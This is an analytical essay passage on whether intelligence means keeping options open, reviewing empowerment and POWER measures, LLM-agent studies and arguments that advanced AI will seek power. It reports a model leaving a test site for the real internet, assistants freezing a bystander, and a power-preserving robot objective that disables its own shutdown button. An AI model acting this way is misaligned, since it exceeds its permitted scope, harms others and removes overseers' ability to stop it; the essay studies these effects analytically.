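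Much younger children seem to enjoy control for its own sake. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1970s in which Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile. Three-month-old babies kicked to make it move, and in similar studies babies continued even when they only glanced at the result. They also smiled when their actions reliably caused an event, but not when the same event happened regardless of what they did. These findings are better evidence for the drive claim than the machines are, although kicking a mobile isn't obviously an example of intelligent behaviour.

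In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) had 24 adults and 26 children aged eight to twelve play Crafter for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective. Crafter is a game similar to Minecraft in which players can gather food, mine and make tools. Among both adults and children, players with higher empowerment reached more of the game's milestones, as did those with higher entropy, a measure of the variety of situations a player visited.

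The way Lidayan and colleagues calculated empowerment explains part of the correlation. They estimated it from what each player had experienced, treated untried actions as having unpredictable effects, and added up the results over every situation. A player who tries more things in more places will therefore tend to get a higher total and also reach more milestones, whatever their motive. The study also provides tentative evidence that goals matter. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who more often stated a goal ("I need meat!") reached many more milestones, with a correlation of 0.80. The sample is very small, and Lidayan and colleagues call this result preliminary.

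### Scoring language models

If keeping options open is a sign of intelligence, measuring it could help researchers test AI systems without writing tasks for them. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces a method for this called EELMA, which measures effective empowerment, the mutual information between the actions an agent actually takes and the states it later reaches. Unlike ordinary empowerment, effective empowerment depends on the agent's own choices, so it is more likely to reflect skill.

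Language models act through text, and different text can describe the same state, as in "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". EELMA deals with this difficulty.

1. Record many runs, noting what the model observed, what it did and what it observed at some randomly chosen later step.
2. Use a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
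3. Train one scorer to pick out the true later observation from a set of wrong ones, given only the current observation.
4. Train another to do the same when it also knows the action.
5. Subtract the first scorer's score for the true later observation from the second's, and average the difference over all the runs.

The average is high if knowing the action makes the future much easier to predict. In a small grid world and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the researchers could calculate the true values directly, and the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with them. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put everything in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

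Song and colleagues then compared effective empowerment with success. In the puzzle, effective empowerment fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits when they stopped a model from reasoning in writing before it acted, and the model's performance fell too. They also tested four models on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, it was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, did worse (−0.04 to 0.16).

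These correlations need a separate measure of ability, and the choice of measure matters. Song and colleagues used discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success that takes more steps. Their figures for two of the sites show the effect of this discounting.

| Site | Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
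| Reddit | GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| Reddit | o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |
| Shop administration | GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 0.046 | 0.36 |
| Shop administration | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 0.069 | 0.46 |
| Shop administration | o3 | 17.0% | 0.060 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o had the highest discounted reward of these models on both sites, and also the highest empowerment. But o3 completed the most tasks on both, and its empowerment was about the same as that of GPT-4o-mini, which completed the fewest. Empowerment is therefore a much worse guide for someone who cares more about whether a model finishes a task than how quickly it does.

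One exception was Qwen2.5-32B, which did badly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment because it left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs. In a separate test of customer service for a shop, every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, and the smallest models had the highest empowerment because they invented many kinds of invalid command and got back many kinds of error message. Song and colleagues reasonably treat these results as failures of the measure. But anyone who defines intelligence as keeping options open has no grounds for doing so, and would have to conclude that Qwen2.5-32B was intelligent and the tasks were a bad test.

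The theory behind the method also starts from goals. Song and colleagues use an earlier proof that effective empowerment sets a minimum for an agent's average reward. The proof assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over the possible states and that the agent already tends to choose actions with higher rewards. Because the proof links keeping options open to success for agents that pursue goals, keeping options open can't replace goals in the definition.

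Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, had language models play Little Alchemy 2. In 500 attempts, OpenAI's o1 found 177 elements on average, compared with 42 for people, 35 for GPT-4o, and 25 and 9 for two Llama models. Empowerment also influenced o1's choices more than people's, while the other models hardly used it. Inside the larger Llama model, signals related to uncertainty and to the final choice were strongest in the first two layers, but the signal for empowerment was strongest in layer 72. They suggest that the model settles on a choice before it has worked out which elements lead to many others. The results are good evidence that o1, the best player, sought options, but the task was to discover new elements, and players do that by using elements that lead to many others.

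### Options that are never used

Options are useful because an agent can take them, but an agent that only preserves options never takes any. The robot in the middle of its room, for example, stays there. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about agents with many reachable states, which could stay in a small area and switch back and forth among those states. Salge and colleagues accept that empowerment is not meant to drive exploration. Judged by empowerment, an agent that has many options but knows little about its surroundings is already in a perfectly satisfactory position.

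Defenders of empowerment reply that it was meant for agents "in absence of specific goals". On this view, the robot should wait in the middle until someone asks for a cup, and then fetch it.

This is a good defence of the drive claim, but it means giving up the identity claim. Most of what people call intelligent behaviour happens when something is at stake, as when a surgeon operates or an engineer looks for a fault. If option-keeping applies only when nothing else matters, it leaves out both kinds of skill. The agent also needs to tell when nothing else matters, and it can't do that without goals to check.

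In practice, pursuing a goal usually conflicts with keeping options open. A robot may have to decide whether fetching a cup is worth running down its battery, which requires a weight for comparing one bit of empowerment with the cup. The theory of option-keeping doesn't determine this weight, so Turley and Turner had to choose one for the flocking agents that preferred a direction.

The maximum occupancy principle partly avoids the problem, because its agents are rewarded for the paths they take and so keep moving. But unless a path helps them stay alive, they have no reason to prefer a useful one to an equally varied useless one.

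### Closing options on purpose

Skilled action often reduces options. In a chess pattern called the smothered mate, a player gives up the queen beside the enemy king. A rook has to capture it, and a knight then gives checkmate because the king's own pieces block every escape. The queen is the most mobile piece, so giving it up normally leaves the player with far fewer moves. Checkmate ends the game and leaves both players with none. A player who wanted to keep as many chess positions within reach as possible would avoid winning and prolong the game for as long as the rules allowed.

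As with Wissner-Gross's tunnel, one can extend the horizon beyond the game, to the prize money or invitations that a win might bring. This works for a professional in a tournament, but someone who beats her brother in a casual game can play just as well without gaining any such options.

The reply fits a specialist's training better. A doctor who spends years learning neurosurgery gives up most other careers, but learns to do things that few others can. Whether she has more options than before depends on how finely we count operations compared with careers. There is no obvious right way to count them, and her decision to specialise can be sensible whether or not the total goes up.

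People also remove options to protect themselves from their own future choices, for example by locking away a phone before an exam. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) studies planners that give too much weight to whatever is immediate and know that they do. It models their choices as routes through a network and proves that deleting a small fraction of the links can greatly increase the rewards they collect, compared with the worst case on the full network. An ideal planner would not benefit from losing links. But a planner that knows its bias and removes options to work around it seems more intelligent than one that doesn't, even though it has fewer options.

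Commitment can also help other people, who can't plan around a robot that might do either of two things next. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) considers a robot whose purpose is to increase what people are able to achieve. It proves that, when there is one person and both choose perfectly, the robot does no worse at this if it commits to its best policy straight away, giving up its own freedom of action so that the person can rely on it.

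Agents that commit too little to their goals may achieve less. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared people and language models on a task in which they could stick with a goal or switch to another. People were biased towards sticking with their current goal and completed about 39 goals on average. Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, was biased towards switching and completed only 20. GPT-5 was more persistent than people but completed slightly fewer goals, about 37, so more persistence wasn't always better. A comparison of a few models can't show that switching caused Centaur's low total, but the result fits the ordinary view that getting things done requires a willingness to ignore alternatives.

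### Counting wins in Go

Wissner-Gross has used board games as evidence for his own view. He told Gizmodo that good players of chess and Go "try to preserve as much freedom of action as possible". He called Go an excellent case study because the best programs of the time chose the move that "preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins". The programs found that move by sampling possible futures, much as an agent would to estimate a causal entropic force.

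But maximising the fraction of futures that are wins is different from maximising the number of futures. Suppose one move leaves 1,000 possible continuations, of which 400 are wins, and another leaves 10, of which 9 are wins. An agent that keeps its options open chooses the first move because it leaves more futures, and would still choose it if it counted only the winning ones. A Go program of the kind Wissner-Gross describes chooses the second, because 90% of its continuations are wins, compared with 40% for the first.

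The program needs a definition of winning before it can calculate the fraction of futures that are wins, so the calculation already depends on a goal. If a programmer made losing the goal instead, the program could sample exactly the same futures in the same way but would choose very different moves. The set of open futures therefore isn't enough to explain what the program does. It estimates how likely each move is to achieve a given goal, which makes it a good example of intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense.

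Freedom of action can still be a useful clue in such games, as Klyubin and colleagues noted for Othello. Strong players use it as a rule of thumb and drop it when they see a way to win.

### Choosing which futures count

The designer of an option-keeping measure must decide which differences between futures matter. Suppose a corner of the robot's room has a keypad that can set a display to any of 100 numbers in one step. If the sensor reads only the robot's position, the robot can reach three outcomes in one step from the corner and five from the middle, so the middle scores higher. If the sensor also reads the display, the corner offers 102 outcomes (6.67 bits) and the middle still offers five (2.32 bits). By adding the display to the sensor, the designer has in effect directed the robot to go to the corner and use the keypad, although the program contains no reward.

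How finely the world is described matters as much as what the description includes. Takahashi and Hayashi note that continuous readings require choosing a resolution or level of noise. If the resolution were coarse in one part of the world and fine in another, the finely described part would look full of options.

Lidayan and colleagues' experiment shows how much the description of a game can change a result. Besides people, they studied software agents in Crafter and trained some of them to seek entropy. These agents ended up with lower entropy than the other trained agents, probably because the training and the measurement used different descriptions of the game. The agents learned from everything on their screen, including details that make no practical difference, such as the exact positions of trees. The researchers measured entropy using only what the player was facing, what it was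 carrying and whether its health or supplies had just improved. They had good reasons for this choice, but it builds in a view about what is worth varying.

Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only observations about which the agent has a preference, such as cheese and shocks. This would avoid the problem they had with the standard version of their maze, where empowerment was at its maximum from the start. The repair is sensible, but it explicitly makes the measure depend on the agent's goals. Stopping the wandering model from scoring well on Reddit would require a similar decision that pages outside the test site don't count.

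Legg and Hutter's definition also involves choices, and a strange enough choice of universal computer could give most of the weight to strange tasks. But the definition includes its goals explicitly, and it gives every simulable environment with bounded reward some weight above zero, however small. An option-keeping measure gives no weight to anything the designer leaves out of the description, so a robot whose sensor doesn't detect a cup has no reason to avoid breaking it.

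Averaging over many sensors and horizons, as Legg and Hutter average over environments, would make the measure less arbitrary. But someone would still have to choose the weights for that average and justify the choice.

### Which claims survive

Keeping options open is neither sufficient nor necessary for intelligent behaviour. A robot with a broken computer can have as many options as one whose computer works, and a chess player can show great skill by giving options up. Defenders of the definition can either limit it to moments when nothing is at stake or count only the futures that serve a goal. Both changes make the definition more plausible by using goals to identify intelligent behaviour, which options were supposed to do.

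The claim that empowerment is a sign of intelligence holds in a limited form. Among agents that are reasonably competent and stay on task, those with more effective empowerment often do better. However, checking those conditions requires ordinary tests of ability, so empowerment can supplement such tests but can't replace them.

The drive claim holds up best. Keeping options open is often a good policy for an agent that expects a task but doesn't know which one. There is some evidence that people act this way, though the star machines count against it. Whether the policy is good also depends on which tasks are likely. For example, a robot that is only ever asked for the cup in the corner should wait in the corner, even if it would have more options elsewhere.

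## Is having more options the same as having more power?

In one common philosophical sense, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Option-keeping scores measure something close to this, but they count every outcome an agent could bring about, whether or not anyone would want it. For example, someone with the keys to a hundred empty rooms has many options for where to go, but those options give them little power to achieve a goal such as making dinner.

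### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues turned this sense of power into a measure, which they write in capitals as POWER. For a state s and a discount rate γ, it is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)], where E averages over reward functions R drawn from a distribution D.

- R gives a reward for being in each state. It stands for one goal the agent might have.
- D gives the probability of each reward function.
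- V*(s, γ) is the optimal value, the total discounted reward that an agent with goal R expects if it starts in s and follows the best policy.
- R(s) is the reward for the starting state. The formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over where it starts.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

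In the simplest case, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end stays there forever and gets 1/2 on average, so the dead end's POWER is 1/2. If the agent can instead stay where it is forever or move to one other state and stay there, it picks the state with the higher reward. The higher of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the starting state's POWER is 2/3.

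How much POWER a choice gives the agent depends on how long the choice lasts. If the other state always sends the agent straight back, it can collect that state's reward only every other step, and with γ = 0.9 the agent's POWER is 0.59.

With n lasting choices, POWER is n/(n + 1), which is always below 1. A second choice adds 1/6, but a tenth adds less than 1/100, because the best of nine is usually good already. Empowerment has no such limit, since doubling the number of reachable outcomes always adds 1 bit.

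POWER also depends on D. If the only goal an agent could have is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states under every rearrangement of the rewards. Suppose we assign rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in all six possible ways to the dead end and the two lasting choices. The dead end has more POWER in the two arrangements that give it 0.9, and less in the other four. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that if one state's options contain a copy of another's, the first state has more POWER than the second in at least as many rearrangements as it has less.

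### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that POWER gives more sensible answers than empowerment, partly because empowerment can depend on whether the horizon is odd or even. Suppose an agent in a hub must step into one of two side rooms and then step back. After an odd number of steps it could be in either side room, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it is always in the hub, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values as the horizon grows, whereas POWER converges to about 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

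They also object that empowerment ignores the path. For example, an agent might pass through a red or a green room and then stay in a north or a south room. In one building, the red room leads only north and the green room only south. In a second building, both coloured rooms lead both ways. In both buildings, the agent could be in either of two rooms after any given number of moves, so its empowerment at the start is 1 bit at every horizon. But if the rewards are in the red room and the south room, the agent can collect both only in the second building. With random rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER at the start is about 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second.

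Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment could be adjusted, perhaps by measuring the capacity from actions to the whole path. This would give 1 bit in the restricted building and 2 bits in the other, and the hub's score would rise steadily with the horizon. So their examples count against scoring only the end point, not against counting futures. They still prefer POWER for Markov decision processes because it is built from optimal value.

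"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also calls empowerment's horizon arbitrary, whereas POWER uses the agent's own discount rate. But POWER has a similar problem. The paper proves that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, POWER differs by at most 0.01 between neighbouring tiles in the robot's room and by at most 0.04 between the corner and the middle, so a robot this patient has almost no reason to leave the corner.

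Like empowerment, POWER assumes that the agent can find its best option. As Turner and colleagues point out, some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They describe an agent with five possible final states, two of which it can reach only by finding one particular action among more than it could ever try. Its average reward is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five. They suggest replacing the best possible policy in the definition with the best one the agent knows. An agent could then gain power just by learning, even if its available options stayed the same.

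### An older theorem about menus

Economists had linked flexibility to uncertain goals decades earlier. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered someone who picks a menu now and an item from it later. He allowed a menu of fish and chicken to be better than either one alone. This would be impossible if she knew what she would want, because a menu would then be worth exactly as much as its best item. *Closure operators* (2022) calls his two assumptions about how she ranks menus "desire for flexibility" and "ordinal submodularity".

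- A menu is at least as good as any part of it.
- If adding some items to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a larger menu that contains it makes no difference either.

Anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if by the formula

V(A) = Σ μ(s) · max u_s(x), where the maximum is over the items x in menu A and the sum is over her possible future tastes s.

Here μ(s) is the weight on taste s, and u_s(x) is how much she would like item x with that taste. Suppose she is equally likely to want fish or chicken, and values the dish she wants at 1 and the other at 0.4. A menu with one dish is worth 0.7 and a menu with both is worth 1.

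POWER has the same form as Kreps's model. The set of futures an agent can reach is the menu, and the reward functions are the tastes. For each reward function, the agent takes the best future it can reach. The likeness also holds for a series of choices, since *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's idea to that case and derives Bellman equations, which define optimal value step by step.

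But Turner and colleagues start with a distribution over goals and work out what options are worth, while Kreps argues in the opposite direction, proving that we can describe someone who likes options as unsure of her tastes.

Kreps's theorem also covers simple counting. Suppose the robot ranks tiles by how many tiles it can reach from each within two steps. This ranking meets both of Kreps's conditions, and the tastes that produce it are 25 equally likely wishes, each to be on a particular tile. From the middle the robot could fulfil 13 of the 25 wishes, and from a corner only 6. So where nothing depends on chance, empowerment ranks situations by the probability of being able to fulfil a random wish, as if every outcome the sensor can distinguish were an equally likely goal, even though its formula contains no goals.

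This doesn't mean that the robot has such wishes. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that models like Kreps's can't separate tastes from beliefs about how likely each taste is. If we double how much someone would enjoy fish and chicken under one taste and halve the probability of that taste, every menu keeps its value. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes prefer to commit to a shorter menu, such as a dieter who would rather the menu had no cake.

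The choice of measure often doesn't affect which of two states gives an agent more power. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, compares the full sets of futures that an agent can bring about from different states. If one state's set includes all of another's, then every measure that never falls when futures are added will rank it at least as high. These measures can rank two states in opposite orders only when neither set includes the other. Oberman's example is a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel. To say which of them has more power, we have to decide how much different futures matter.

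### A chain from success to influence

A result from November 2026 relates empowerment to success at goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, consider a person who uses a machine that doesn't know what she wants. She has one of N equally likely goals, and no outcome satisfies two of them. They prove that

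B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ empowerment.

G is her goal, A is her sequence of actions and ξ is everything that then happens. B is a lower bound calculated from how often she would succeed at each goal.

Suppose Ann wants either tea or coffee from a machine with a button for each. Each button works nine times in ten, and otherwise an error light comes on.

1. Ann would get what she wanted 90% of the time with either goal. An observer who guesses her goal from the drink that appears is therefore wrong at most 10% of the time. Fano's inequality turns an error rate into a limit on uncertainty, and here it leaves at most 0.47 of the original 1 bit. The floor B is the rest, 0.53 bits.
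2. I(G; ξ) is what they call goal revelation, the mutual information between her goal and what happens. A drink reveals her goal completely and the error light reveals nothing, so it is 0.9 bits.
3. I(A → ξ) is the directed information, which counts only the influence of actions on what happens afterwards. Ann's goal can affect the machine only through her actions, so the outcome can't reveal more about her goal than this. It is also 0.9 bits here, because she never presses buttons at random.
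4. Empowerment is the most directed information that any way of pressing the buttons could produce, and Ann's way is one of them. With two buttons it is 0.9 bits too. If someone adds a third button that reliably changes the colour of the display, it rises to 1.52 bits, while the other three quantities stay the same.

Empowerment here means the closed-loop version, measured over the whole path.

The lowest link is a floor that rises with Ann's success, and not a measure of her power itself. The measure behind it comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They define a person's individual power as

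I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, with the sum running over every goal g she might have.

C(g) is the probability, discounted for delay, that she would reach g if she tried. A higher ζ gives more weight to reliable success. Someone who is sure to reach whichever of k goals she chooses scores log₂ k bits. This score can be higher than empowerment, so the chain does not show that empowerment is an upper limit on power.

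### Useless colours and crossed wires

The chain implies that someone who can reach her goals has some empowerment, but neither empowerment nor goal revelation guarantees that she can reach any goal.

In a simple example, Ann has three turns at a machine with seven switches that each change a colour on the screen and two buttons that each do something she wants. If the machine responds only to the switches, she can flip one of the seven or wait at each turn, which gives 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If it responds only to the buttons, she can press one of them once, on any of the three turns, or never press either, which gives 7 histories, or 2.81 bits. A machine that maximised her empowerment would respond to the switches and leave her unable to do either thing she wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work through a version with four goals, in which the colours give 9 bits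 and the goals 3.70, and prove that the gap can be as large as one likes.

Now suppose someone crosses the wires in the drinks machine, so the tea button gives coffee and the coffee button gives tea. An observer who knows about the wiring can still tell what Ann wanted, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. Her success rate drops from 90% to zero, and the floor drops to zero with it.

Ann would presumably notice the crossed wires after a cup or two and start pressing the other button, but the proof assumes her behaviour stays the same. POWER assumes the best possible policy, so it would give the two machines the same score, as empowerment would. Whether crossed wires take away someone's power depends on whether she knows about them and gets a second try.

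Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in simulations that weren't designed to separate them, using 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. The floor averaged 0.27 bits, goal revelation 0.50 and empowerment 0.59. Individual power averaged 1.23 bits, well above empowerment.

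Empowerment and goal revelation ranked a random pair of states in the same order about 88% of the time, and empowerment and the floor did so about 79% of the time. But the same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in only 58% of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 42%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this level of agreement to a coin flip, though two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. As they point out, the simulations also make agreement more likely, because every outcome is something the person might want and no wires are crossed. Empowerment seems a reasonable rough guide to someone's power in such cases, but risky for a machine to maximise.

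### Power to and power over

All of this concerns the power to bring things about, which is different from power over other agents, meaning control over what they do or can do. For example, a hermit on a well-equipped island can bring about many things but has no power over anyone.

Oberman defines power differently for a person and for the AI that advises her. The person's power is what she can guarantee for herself whatever the adviser tells her, and the adviser's power is how far it can move the world from the course it would have taken if she had acted alone. By this definition, an adviser that could only cause damage would still have power, even if the damage served no goal.

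Keeping one's own options open can create power over others by accident. Suppose Ann and Ben are in a corridor of five tiles that is too narrow for them to pass each other, and Ben is on tile 1. Ann scores each position only by how many tiles she can reach from it, so Ben's options don't affect her choice. Within two steps, she can reach four tiles from tile 3 and three from tile 5, so she prefers tile 3, which leaves Ben with two reachable tiles instead of three. Within four steps, she can reach four tiles from either position, so she no longer has a reason to stand in his way.

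*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, the study whose flock split into opposing bands, treats other agents' actions as interference. In its simplest form, an agent's capacity is

½ · log₂[1 + signal / (noise + interference)].

With a signal of 3 and noise of 1, an agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If another agent adds interference of 2, it falls to half a bit. So an agent can gain control when others do less, even if the agents aren't competing for anything.

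The same study tested this on two motorised pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic tendon. Each pendulum acted to maximise control over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it usually swung upright and held the weaker one down. When they were about equally strong, both could get upright together, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. When one pendulum maximised its partner's empowerment instead of its own, the partner could get upright with a motor that would otherwise have been too weak.

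In another test, 99 members of a flock worked to increase the empowerment of a single leader. They all flew in the same direction and the leader flew the opposite way, so they gave up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's.

### The bystander's options

The flock suggests a problem for AI assistants that try to empower their users. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied it on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, where a user and a bystander each walked to their own goals. They trained an assistant either to raise the user's empowerment over three steps or to work out the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

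The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to help with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, the assistant blocked a narrow gap. Assistants that could freeze the bystander often did so when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-helping assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The empowering assistant had less reason to freeze anyone, because it already assumed the bystander would move at random when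 it calculated the user's empowerment.

These figures depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left the box where it was. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, this would not count as disempowerment. Small grids also make it hard for agents to stay out of each other's way, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The differences between assistants on the same layouts are more informative, because only the training objective changed.

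Yang and colleagues also prove that a bystander loses overall if the losses from choices that help the user at the bystander's expense outweigh the bystander's gains from the assistant's other choices. This is little more than adding up gains and losses, and it doesn't show when choices that harm the bystander will be common.

They then had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 new layouts. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Combining both people's empowerment in one objective requires someone to decide how much each person's options count.

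### An objective for everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham propose an answer to that question. They combine the individual power of everyone affected, I₁, I₂ and so on, into a single score,

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I), with the sum running over all the people.

The parameter ξ sets how much weight the score gives to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total is the same but P is about −0.09. If both start with 1 bit and one loses it, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham then combine P over time and over uncertain outcomes, again with a penalty for low values. Their robot favours actions that raise the result but does not always take the top-scoring one, in case the measure leaves out something important.

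They derive what such a robot would do in several toy cases, one of which shows how extra options can reduce power. In this case, the robot chooses how long a menu to offer someone who makes mistakes. If she is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the item she wants as any particular other item, and ζ is 2, her individual power is 0.63 bits with two items, 1.09 bits with six and 0.65 bits with twenty. The robot would therefore offer about six. A robot that maximised empowerment in the usual sense would make the menu as long as possible, because empowerment is calculated as if she never picks the wrong item.

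The robot would also ask people to confirm orders, since a mistaken order that nobody can undo would leave them with fewer choices later. It would usually let people pause it, but in most of the cases Heitzig and Potham analysed, it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. So an objective designed to preserve human power can lead a robot to take away one of the most important powers people have over it. Heitzig and Potham list this among effects that may or may not be undesirable. They haven't tested the objective on people, and they leave open how to treat one person's power over another.

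### When one agent's options cost another's

More options for one agent mean fewer for another when both need something only one can use at a time, such as a tile in a narrow corridor. The same can happen without scarcity if one agent's control depends on the other being predictable or still, as with the linked pendulums and the frozen bystander. Otherwise, both agents can gain options together. If Ann opens a locked door that Ben can also use, both can reach more rooms.

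An agent that seeks options for itself will open the door or block the corridor if doing so gives it more options. To predict the effect on everyone else, we need to know what they share with the agent and what its objective counts, as well as how many options it seeks.

The balance of power can shift even when nobody loses an option. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that does research to help people and tells them everything it finds, but some of the findings make sense only to the robot. People gain power, but the robot may gain more. People are then better able to achieve goals they can pursue independently, but the robot's larger gain can leave them worse off when they compete with it for something, such as a piece of land at auction.

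## Does the definition make power-seeking true by definition?

Someone who defines intelligence as keeping options open can argue as follows that advanced AI will seek power.

1. Intelligent behaviour is behaviour that maximises an agent's options.
2. Having more options means having more power.
3. Advanced AI will be intelligent.
4. Therefore, advanced AI will seek power.

The conclusion that advanced AI will seek power follows if "intelligent" means the same thing throughout the argument. Someone can have many options and little power, as the keys to a hundred empty rooms show, but suppose that maximising options always means seeking power. Then "intelligent agents seek power" is true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", whatever machines turn out to be like. The only empirical claim is that advanced AI will be intelligent. Under the definition, this means that advanced AI will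 maximise its options, which restates the conclusion, so someone who doubts the conclusion has no reason to accept the claim.

Suppose a food critic defines good cooking as cooking with plenty of butter, but the owner of a new restaurant uses "good cooks" to mean cooks whose food customers enjoy. If the owner promises to hire good cooks, the critic can't conclude from the butter definition that the food will be fattening. The critic would have to check how much butter those cooks use.

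### Two meanings of "intelligent"

Most people would accept that advanced AI will be intelligent, because they take "intelligent" to mean good at tasks. Companies train AI systems to write code or answer questions, test them on such tasks and sell the ones that do well. This is a good reason to expect future systems to be good at tasks, but not to expect them to maximise their options. Someone who accepts that AI will be intelligent in this sense and concludes that it will maximise its options is equivocating, because the conclusion depends on a different definition of "intelligent".

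| If "intelligent" means | Does intelligent behaviour maximise options? | Will advanced AI be intelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Good at a wide range of tasks | Perhaps, but this needs evidence | Very probably |
| Maximising options | Yes, by definition | Only if it will maximise its options, which is the point in dispute |

One could repair the argument by adding the empirical claim that AI systems which are good at tasks will also maximise their options. But the definition of intelligence would then be unnecessary, because the argument would go from skill to options and from options to power. The evidence for the added claim is also mixed. In Song and colleagues' tests on two websites, o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o-mini but had about the same empowerment.

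Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines advanced capabilities separately from power-seeking. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best people at certain tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. Making plans to reach objectives is a separate property, as is understanding what the system could gain from power over people. A system could have all of these properties and still not seek power. Carlsmith argues that many such systems would seek it, because power would help them reach their objectives, but someone could accept his description of the systems and reject that argument.

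Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's existence equivocates on "intelligence". As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escapes human control would need general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. But intelligence is independent of goals only if it is instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching given goals.

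Müller and Cannon argue that neither general nor purely instrumental intelligence need make a machine dangerous. People can ask whether their goals are good ones and change them, so a machine with general intelligence could do the same and might drop a harmful goal. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never consider anything beyond its task. The Go program AlphaGo plays at a superhuman level but has no information about the world outside the board, and it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of these things couldn't also wonder whether winning at Go matters.

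Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine can reconsider its goals, but it has to judge them by its current goal. If it wants to make paperclips and considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will judge which goal would lead to more paperclips, and that will usually be the one it already has. Häggström allows that the matter is less settled if there are objective moral truths.

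His reply seems to avoid equivocation, because "intelligence" can mean skill at reaching goals in both premises. The option-keeping argument can't use the same defence. If "intelligence" means skill at reaching goals, advanced AI will very probably be intelligent, but that definition doesn't imply that it will maximise its options.

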